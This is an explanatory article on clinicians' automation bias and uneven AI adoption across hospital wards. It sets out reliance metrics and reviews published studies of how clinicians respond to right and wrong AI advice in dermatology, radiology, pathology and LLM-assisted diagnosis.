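# Automation bias and uneven AI adoption within a hospital

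## What automation bias and uneven adoption mean in a hospital

Many hospitals now use software that advises staff about individual patients, but they rarely switch it on everywhere at once. For example, a woman is recovering from abdominal surgery on a ward where a computer recalculates her risk of getting worse every hour and shows it as green, yellow or red. On her second evening the colour changes from green to yellow, so a nurse starts checking her more often and a doctor orders blood tests. The next morning the ward needs her bed, and porters take her two floors up to a ward that does not yet have the software. Her illness is the same, but no colour appears beside her name any more. The new team has only its own observations and whatever the first team remembered to hand over.

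The patient is invented, but the software is a real early warning system called CONCERN. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes the system, which researchers tested by giving it to some hospital units and not others. It produces an hourly score from patterns in nurses' work, including how often and when they assess a patient. Liu explains in a summary of the trial that staff see low, medium or high risk in the three colours.

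Her transfer is a case of uneven adoption, meaning differences inside one organisation in who has an AI tool, who uses it and whose patients it covers. If the score had wrongly stayed green before she moved, and the nurse had skipped a routine check because of it, that would have been a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough independent checking.

### The tools

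Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a specific patient. The oldest familiar form is the alert, a message that appears when, say, a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Risk scores estimate the chance of a future event, such as a sudden decline or a missed appointment. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) calls these tools predictive AI, whether they use machine learning or older statistical models. Image readers mark suspicious areas on a scan. Advisers that run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text, suggest diagnoses or answer clinical questions.

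AI scribes record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the note, a task called ambient documentation. They fit the definition less neatly because a draft note is not strictly advice. But someone still has to decide whether the note is right, and a wrong dose in a signed note can mislead anyone who reads it later.

When software flags a possible lung cancer, suggests sepsis or drafts a message to a patient, the clinician is the "final filter", in the words of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). This is safe only if people review the output well and consistently, and AHRQ warns that they do not always do so.

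*Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decision support from decision substitution. If the reasons behind a recommendation are too complex for anyone to assess in the time available, a clinician who accepts it has not really made a decision, even if the product is sold as decision support. In the paper's example, a discharge-planning algorithm with access only to the medical record may judge a patient fit to go home with physiotherapy, although the patient cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs.

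### The errors

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Both terms describe what a clinician did, whereas automation bias is a tendency in how people decide and only one possible explanation of over-reliance. A doctor who carefully examines a wrong suggestion and still agrees with it has over-relied on it, but might have made the same mistake without it. Researchers therefore prefer to record the clinician's answer before and after the advice appears and count how often the answer changes.

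Wrong advice can do harm through commission errors, in which someone acts on it, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both in a simulation with 120 medical students. The examples below are hypothetical, but each kind of tool can lead to both errors.

| Tool | Commission error | Omission error |
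|---|---|---|
| Prescribing alert | A doctor withholds a safe drug after a false warning | A doctor prescribes two drugs that interact because no warning appeared |
| Risk score | A team treats a patient for sepsis that the patient does not have | A nurse postpones a check because the score is green |
| Image reader | A radiologist recalls a healthy woman over a harmless shadow that the software marked | A radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked |
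| LLM adviser | A doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from the list | A doctor never considers a disease that the list leaves out |
| AI scribe | A clinician signs a note containing a finding nobody made | A clinician signs a note that lacks an allergy the patient mentioned |

Omission errors are harder to notice after the fact, because the hospital's records contain no alert to go back to. They also overlap with automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, roughly distinguishes complacency, which tends to arise when people juggle several tasks and stop watching the automated one, from automation bias, which means actively favouring the machine's answer and can occur when the person has nothing else to do. Commission errors are a fairly clear sign of automation bias, but omission errors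 could come from either.

### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary is older than clinical AI and comes largely from the study of pilots and other operators of automated equipment. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it), which correspond closely to over-reliance and under-reliance. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), used the same distinction and noted that people often do both.

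Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are going to deteriorate, and a score correctly flags 16 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 980. Staff then receive 114 warnings, of which 98 are false. A nurse who learns to discount the warnings is right that most are false, but will sometimes miss one of the 16 patients who are going to deteriorate.

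Their paper also used the term "abuse" for automation that designers build, or managers introduce, without due regard for its effect on human performance. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so on their account bad reliance is partly a management failure.

The term automation bias grew out of aviation research in the same decade. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition already included omission and commission errors. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) trace both errors to the 1997 idea of misuse and apply them to surgeons who work with AI. It is less certain whether LLMs make the bias worse.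 The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) suggests that fluent and assured text could plausibly convey more confidence than it deserves, but none of the studies identified in the review had tested this directly.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is the standard early survey for healthcare, a systematic review published online that year and in print in 2012. Goddard's thesis describes the review process in full. Searches between September 2009 and January 2010 found 13,821 papers. Screening titles and abstracts cut these to 467, of which 119 merited a full reading, and the final review included 74 studies. Most came from healthcare and aviation, and many of the medical ones concerned software that marks suspicious areas on scans.

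Only four of the 74 studies were similar enough to pool. Three tested people reading electrocardiograms, and one tested nurses checking drug orders for errors. Participants who saw the computer's wrong output made the corresponding mistake in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who did not. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. These were hard cases, and people often made the same mistakes unaided, so attributing every error that followed wrong advice to the computer would greatly overstate its effect.

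Goddard therefore regarded the clearest measure of automation bias as how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the system. In four studies this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The same systems often improved accuracy overall. In one of the four studies, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong. In another, answers improved in 12% of cases and got worse in 6%. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would have seen the gain but missed the new errors.

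The review can't be used to estimate a rate for today's tools. Its searches ended well before LLMs were used on hospital wards, few of its studies were designed to measure automation bias, and they rarely reported how accurate the software was. Results also differed on which type of error is more common. One aviation study found omission errors at a rate of 55% and no commission errors, while two other studies found more commission errors than omission errors. The review does show that automation bias occurs across quite different tasks and professions.

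### Four ways adoption can be uneven

Adoption can differ **by unit**, as it did for the woman in the example. A hospital may start with intensive care, or with whichever ward volunteered.

Adoption can differ **by clinician**. Two doctors on the same ward may hold different licences for an AI scribe, or both may have an LLM adviser that only one of them uses. The patient usually doesn't know which tools each doctor uses.

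Differences **by patient** are harder to see from the ward office. A risk score may not run for children, or for someone who arrived an hour ago and has too few measurements on file. A patient may refuse to let an AI scribe record the conversation. A ward can therefore have the software but use it for few eligible patients, so the useful measure is coverage, the share of eligible patients in a unit or group for whom the tool is on and visible to staff.

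Finally, adoption varies **over time**. In a staggered rollout, where units or clinicians get the tool on different dates, a patient admitted in March may have no score and the same patient readmitted in October may have one. Outages cause the same variation within a single night.

Uneven adoption is not necessarily a fault. A hospital that starts using AI on two wards can find problems before they reach twenty. But the patients on the other eighteen wards did not choose to wait, and the hospital needs to know how the delay harms or protects them.

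### How common the tools are

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country, and found that 81% used some kind of AI. Generative AI, the kind that produces new text, had reached 77%, up from 32% a year earlier. Of all hospitals, 73% used AI scribes, 70% used risk prediction for inpatients, 55% used AI to help read images and 54% used AI for clinical decision support, which the survey listed separately. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system or used records software from Epic, the market leader, were considerably more likely to have AI.

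These figures count a hospital as a user whether the tool runs on one ward or on all of them. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that 62.6% of Epic hospitals had an AI scribe in June 2025, but it counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had adopted a scribe or was in the process of doing so. The paper acknowledges that partial rollouts could lead to misclassification.

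The few figures on AI use within organisations suggest that partial adoption is normal. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in select areas and 2% ran it across the whole enterprise. The gap is very wide, although the figures come from a consultancy and "at scale" is a loose term.

Use also varies from person to person. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 physicians said they used AI professionally, but only about 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care. Twenter (2026) reports in *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles* that daily use among nurses had doubled to 32%, mostly for patient education, communication and administrative work. Neither survey shows how use is spread within a single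 hospital, though some hospitals probably have both users and non-users.

### Why the two problems belong together

A warning tool helps a patient only if it covers that patient and staff act on its correct warnings. Suppose that 100 patients on each of three wards are going to deteriorate, and that a score correctly flags 80% of those it covers. On Ward A, the score covers everyone and staff act on three-quarters of the correct warnings, so 60 patients benefit. On Ward B, staff are just as attentive but the score covers only half the patients, so 30 benefit. On Ward C, the score covers everyone, but staff have grown tired of false alarms and act on only 30 of the 80 correct warnings, so 30 benefit there too. Extending the software to more patients would help only on Ward B, because everyone on Ward C is already covered.

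If the tool wrongly scores a patient green, a similar patient on a ward without it may be safer, because the nurse there has no score to falsely reassure them. So a hospital cannot assume that the ward with the tool gives better care, or that speeding up the rollout is always fair. Both depend on how often the tool is wrong and what staff do when it is.

Staff, like patients, move between wards. A nurse who has used the score for six months and then covers a night shift upstairs, where no software is running, may take the absence of a warning as a good sign. Prolonged reliance may also have weakened the nurse's unaided judgement, an effect known as deskilling. Any resulting omission error would happen on the ward that never had the tool, so an audit of only the wards that have it would miss the error.

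## Measuring whether clinicians rely on AI advice correctly

To judge whether a clinician used AI advice well, a hospital needs to know the clinician's opinion before seeing the advice, the advice, the final decision and the right answer. Medical records hold the final decision and sometimes the advice, but rarely the first opinion, so measuring reliance usually requires a specially designed test.

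### Recording answers before and after the advice

In such a test, the clinician reads a case and gives an answer, then sees the AI's advice and either keeps the answer or changes it. The investigators compare the first answer, the advice and the final answer with the correct one. Having the first answer lets them separate mistakes the AI caused from those people would have made anyway. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) borrowed this design from research on how people use human advisers, and it is now the usual one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which asked for an answer before showing the advice.

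The correct answer for a case can be hard to establish. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests basing it on agreement among several experts, additional laboratory tests or, where available, what later happened to the patient. If the experts often disagree, some apparent reliance errors will actually be errors in the reference answer. The people who set the reference answer should not see the AI's output, because automation bias could affect them too.

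If staff treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear, that absence is also a form of advice. A test of an AI tool that reads scans should therefore record an unmarked scan as "nothing found", so that the test counts both omission and commission errors.

Asking clinicians to answer before they see the AI's advice may change how they behave. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, while eight saw it only after recording their own answers. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong, and they revised only 5% of the answers that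 conflicted with it. The groups were small and the differences modest. Still, if a hospital's tool normally shows its advice at once, staff will probably follow wrong advice more often in practice than in a test that asks for their own answer first.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues summarised the results of such a test in two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the clinician switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right.
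- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the clinician kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0% to 100%, and higher is better. A low RAIR means under-reliance, and a low RSR means over-reliance. Other researchers have since used the formulas, for example in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an experiment in which lay people chose between diagnoses of a cold, influenza and dengue.

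Neither rate includes cases where the clinician and the AI were both right or both wrong at the start. If both were right and the clinician kept their answer, it is unclear whose judgement they relied on. If both were wrong, there was no right answer to adopt or keep. RSR therefore leaves out wrong answers the clinician would have given anyway. Raees and Papangelis note that an older method includes them, because it counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as over-reliance.

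The two rates need to be read together. A clinician who accepts 65% of advice at random will have a RAIR of 65% and an RSR of 35%. Whenever the two rates add up to about 100%, the clinician is not telling good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI whose advice was wrong for half of the 16 reviews. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (28.1% of cases) as when it was right (29.6%), so they were mostly sticking to their first answers. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI did somewhat better, switching in 38.9% of cases when it was right and 30.6% when it was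 wrong. Both groups gave the AI almost the same trust rating (about 4.4 out of 7), so a staff survey about trust would not have shown the difference.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging reliance case by case mixes up how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall into two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The distinction matters in practice because people who misjudge the AI's general accuracy may only need to be told what it is, while people who don't examine individual cases need a different remedy.

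Guo and colleagues also measure both losses by how serious each mistake is. RAIR and RSR count a missed melanoma the same as a misnamed rash, so a hospital that uses them should report results for dangerous conditions separately.

### A worked example from dermatology

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied the two rates to 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, making 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM system that searches medical texts and cites the passages it used, and marked whether each cited passage supported that answer. Finally, they kept or revised their original answer. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

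Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, or from 521 right answers to 608. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. The published counts are detailed enough to work out all eight combinations:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Physician's final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 467 |
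| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 |

The physicians' first answer was wrong and CORA's was right in 171 decisions. They switched to the right answer in 110 of these, so RAIR was 64.3% (95% confidence interval 56.9% to 71.4%). Their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong in 48 decisions. They kept the right answer in 31 of these, so RSR was 64.6% (51.0% to 78.4%).

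The overall result should follow from these rates. The physicians and CORA were both right at the start in 473 decisions. Adding the 110 corrected answers and the 31 that physicians defended against wrong advice gives 614 right answers, six more than the observed 608. In those six decisions, shown in the second row, a physician abandoned a right answer even though CORA agreed with it. A misread passage or an accidental click could explain them. RSR leaves them out because there was no wrong advice to resist. Blaming CORA's wrong answers for all 23 losses, instead of 17, would overstate the harm by about a third.

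When a physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, the physician never switched to the right one. Physicians had a second look at every question, and Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering alone. The lack of any such corrections suggests that this share was small, although seeing CORA give the same wrong answer or a different one may have discouraged physicians from thinking again.

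The example also shows why average accuracy can't replace the two rates. Suppose another group of physicians has the same first answers and receives the same advice. They give up their correct answer every time CORA is wrong, so their RSR is zero, but they accept its advice in 135 of the 171 cases where their first answer was wrong and CORA was right. If they keep their other 473 correct answers, they finish with 608 correct answers, the same 82.6% accuracy as the first group.

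Physicians' accuracy also depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians would have been right more often if they had always copied it. In this test, they lost more right answers through under-reliance (61) than through over-reliance (17). But copying works only while the tool stays accurate, and a hospital that measured accuracy alone would not know how its staff would perform if the tool got worse.

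The AI's accuracy also doesn't measure whether clinicians rely on its advice correctly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the LLM GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues then split the results by whether the physician thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

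| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 93/121 (76.9%) | 17/50 (34.0%) |
| RSR | 8/23 (34.8%) | 23/25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own right answer when they saw no support for CORA's wrong one. When they thought a passage supported the wrong answer, they gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%). They were also more likely to accept CORA's right answers when they saw support for them, abandoning their own first answer in 77% of such cases.

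Support was a useful clue to whether CORA was right. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians rating a question saw support, and 65.8% when they did not. Among the disagreements in the table, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where the physician saw support. Following a supported answer was therefore usually sensible rather than careless, but it left physicians little protection in the 23 cases where CORA was wrong. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

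The comparison does not prove that citations caused physicians to change their minds. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer after seeing that answer, and the investigators did not randomize citation quality. A physician who was already inclined to believe the answer may have judged the passage more generously. The investigators also highlighted relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources, which a commercial product might not do. The gap between 34.8% and 92.0% is hard to attribute to chance, but with only 23 and 25 cases its true size is very uncertain. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

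### Why an override rate is not enough

The override rate is easy to collect because software can log how often clinicians dismiss or ignore an alert. But the rate does not distinguish between ignoring a false warning and ignoring a true one.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 medication alerts from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital, all produced by fixed rules. Physicians overrode 355 of them (92.9%). After reading the patients' records, the reviewers judged that 340 of these overrides (96%) were justified because the alert was not relevant to the patient. However, only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant, and physicians wrongly overrode 15 of those, more than half. In another eight cases, physicians responded wrongly to an irrelevant alert, an error that a count of overrides leaves out.

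The software's log was also misleading. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but Park and colleagues found that physicians often withdrew an order and then placed it again. When they counted any identical order within 48 hours as an override, at least 155 of the 182 became overrides. An earlier study at the hospital, which used only the log, had put the override rate at 61.9%. That rate is not strictly comparable with the one from the later review, because the hospital had changed its alert database and Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that physicians often overrode.

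A falling override rate is equally ambiguous. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports a drop from 87.64% to 33.29% after a hospital introduced a system that scored the AI's confidence, and presents this as an improvement. It may well have been one, but the rate would also fall if clinicians stopped checking the AI's advice. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating an override as a sign of unsafe care, and recommends also tracking the reasons for overrides, response times and patient outcomes.

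### How many cases a hospital needs

RSR is usually the harder rate to estimate, because a good tool is rarely wrong. The standard formula for the number of cases needed is n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the expected rate and d is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. To estimate an RSR of 65% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs 3.84 × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 0.0025, or about 350 cases. Chanda and colleagues had 48, which gives a margin of about 14 points. A hospital that accepts a margin of 10 points needs 88 cases.

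All 350 cases must be ones where the AI is wrong and the clinician's initial answer is right. Only 6.5% of the decisions in the dermatology study met that condition. At that rate, collecting 350 cases would take almost 5,400 decisions, or about 335 physicians answering 16 questions each.

The test needs far fewer decisions if more of the advice is wrong. When CORA was wrong, the physicians' own first answers were right in 48 of 92 decisions, or about half. At that rate, if the advice were wrong half the time, as in the hotel-review experiment, around 1,340 decisions would be enough.

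The formula assumes that every case is independent, but a few trusting clinicians may account for many of the errors. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of relevant cases per clinician and ρ measures how similar one clinician's decisions are to each other. If each clinician has ten relevant cases and ρ is 0.05, the total rises from 350 cases to about 510.

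### Where the cases can come from

**Simulated cases** give the most control, because investigators know the right answer, can record a clinician's first opinion and can decide how often the advice is wrong, as in the trials that planted errors. They can also provide large samples. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, radiologists disagreed with the AI in 1,537 readings and were right in 565 of them. But many of those readings concerned the same patients. The junior radiologists' 838 disagreements came from only 220 patients.

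Clinicians in a simulation also have no real patient to examine, and they may become suspicious if the advice is wrong too often. Studies of other people are a poor substitute for testing a hospital's own staff, because 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used participants without relevant expertise.

**Retrospective review** uses decisions about real patients. It works best for prescribing alerts, because the order that triggers the alert also records the doctor's first answer. A risk score that is always on screen leaves no such record. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a careful version. A researcher checked 300 overrides against criteria for an appropriate override, an attending physician reviewed each one, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The first two agreed very closely, with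 a kappa of 0.93 (kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance). Park and colleagues' reviewers reached only 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the physician had responded appropriately. With agreement that low, a different panel might have reported quite different results.

Reviewers who sample only overrides can find good advice that doctors rejected, but they will miss bad advice that doctors accepted. To find over-reliance, reviewers must also sample accepted advice.

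**Silent running** means operating the tool on current patients while hiding its output from clinicians. It can uncover serious faults before anyone relies on the tool. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when its developers ran it silently. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The patients' ages, the affected side and the image format had all changed. After the developers corrected for this, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

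Silent trials, in which the AI runs without clinicians seeing its output, cannot measure RAIR or RSR because clinicians give no final answer after advice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an evaluation in the UK's National Health Service, counts the absence of automation bias as a safety advantage of this design. A silent trial can show how often the clinician is right and the AI wrong, and the reverse, but only if someone establishes the truth for each patient. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies and finds that far fewer reported checking the AI's output against the clinical truth on site than reported technical measures such as AUC. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) points to a lack of clear guidance on how to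 run such trials.

Silent running and simulation work well together. A hospital can collect the tool's real mistakes during the silent period, remove identifying details and show the cases to staff in a before-and-after test. The test then uses errors the tool makes on the hospital's own patients, and the silent period shows how often to expect them.

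## Estimating how often clinicians will follow wrong advice

A hospital that has not yet tested its own staff can start from published experiments. In nearly all of them, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate, often including specialists with many years of practice. The size of the effect on a real ward is harder to estimate. Published figures range from 7% to 60 percentage points, and much of that spread comes from differences in what was counted and what wrong advice was compared with.

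### Two experiments from 2023

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what a woman needs next. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, but the investigators had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

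| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the publisher, RSNA.

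Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists knew no patient depended on their answers. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens in a screening clinic.

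A trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA the same year did include unaided cases. According to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, clinicians in 13 US states read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, then saw others with an AI model's predictions. Some clinicians also saw an explanation of how the model had analyzed the chest X-ray.

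Unaided clinicians were right 73% of the time. With the normal model they were right 75.9% of the time, or 77.4% with explanations. With a version that the investigators had made systematically biased, accuracy fell to 61.7%, about 11 points below their unaided accuracy. Accuracy with the biased version was 63.9% when clinicians also saw explanations, a difference small enough to be chance. AuntMinnieEurope reports 572 participants, which may include people who did not complete the cases.

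A smaller simulation, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, conflicts with the JAMA trial on whether explanations help. Automation bias occurred in 36.1% of "deliberately discordant" cases without explanations and in about 17% with them. But only six radiologists took part, all at one centre, so the JAMA trial deserves more weight.

### Wrong advice from a language model

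*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

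Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. A tool that made similar errors in one case in 20 would then lower the average score by only 1.4 points, a change few hospitals would notice.

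Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may mislead a physician in the same way, so the trial cannot show that physicians defer to AI more than to other sources.

A different control group would show whether the problem is specific to automation. Its members would receive the same wrong diagnoses, in the same words, but attributed to a colleague or a reference book. If their scores fell just as far, the problem would be wrong advice in general. If physicians did worse when the advice was attributed to an AI model, the extra loss would be specific to automation. Another group, given no advice, would show how much of the 14 points came from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice.

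*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how right and wrong advice affected physicians reviewing chest X-rays. The 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight cases, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made both the radiologists and the other physicians much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference.

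This supports the objection, although the experiment also lacked a group that received no advice. It used a diagnosis prepared by people, whereas an LLM can add fluent reasoning and references. In the dermatology study, physicians abandoned correct answers far more often when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. It is still unknown whether an LLM's writing style misleads physicians more than a colleague's note would.

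For a hospital, the objection changes the explanation more than the risk. If a tool shows a physician a wrong diagnosis they would not otherwise have seen, the patient is worse off, even if a colleague could have caused the same mistake. But the explanation matters for prevention. If staff follow wrong advice from any source, teaching them to distrust AI in particular may do little. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists rated advice as poorer when it was labeled as AI, but the label did not change their accuracy.

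The trial in Pakistan also had no untrained group. Its physicians made the errors despite 20 hours of training, but the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have made more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial of warning cues with 72 AI-trained physicians.

### Right answers given up in pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI model and its real mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The estimate matters because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with the AI's estimate on screen. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial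 errors on the rest.

An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25%. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected an error in 29 assessments and introduced one in 38, or about 7% of the 560.

The same experts became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the typical distance between their estimate and the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results can be true because many estimates improved without crossing the 25% line.

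The experts also tended to compromise with the AI. A standard way to measure this is the weight of advice:

**Weight of advice** = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always stays between 0 and 1 and found an average of 0.51. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a number someone has just seen. The pull was weaker, but still present, when the AI's estimate was worse than the expert's own.

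Anchoring can make a count of wrong switches misleading. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 20%. An expert who first estimates 20%, sees 40% from the AI and settles on 30% has crossed the 25% threshold, so the assessment counts as automation bias. If the true share is instead 30%, an expert who first estimates 30%, sees 70% and settles on 50% has made an error twice as large, but it does not count because every number is above 25%.

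Some of the 38 switches may also have been unrelated to the AI. Such estimates vary widely between pathologists, and the same pathologist may well give a different figure two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI, so the study cannot separate the model's influence from ordinary inconsistency.

### Why 7% and 60 points are not comparable

The pathology rate is the number of times experts changed a right answer to a wrong one, divided by the total number of AI-assisted assessments. That total includes assessments in which the AI was right and others in which the expert was already wrong. The mammography figure, by contrast, covers only cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

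In the dermatology study, physicians switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 17 times. That was 35% of the right answers at risk, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions.

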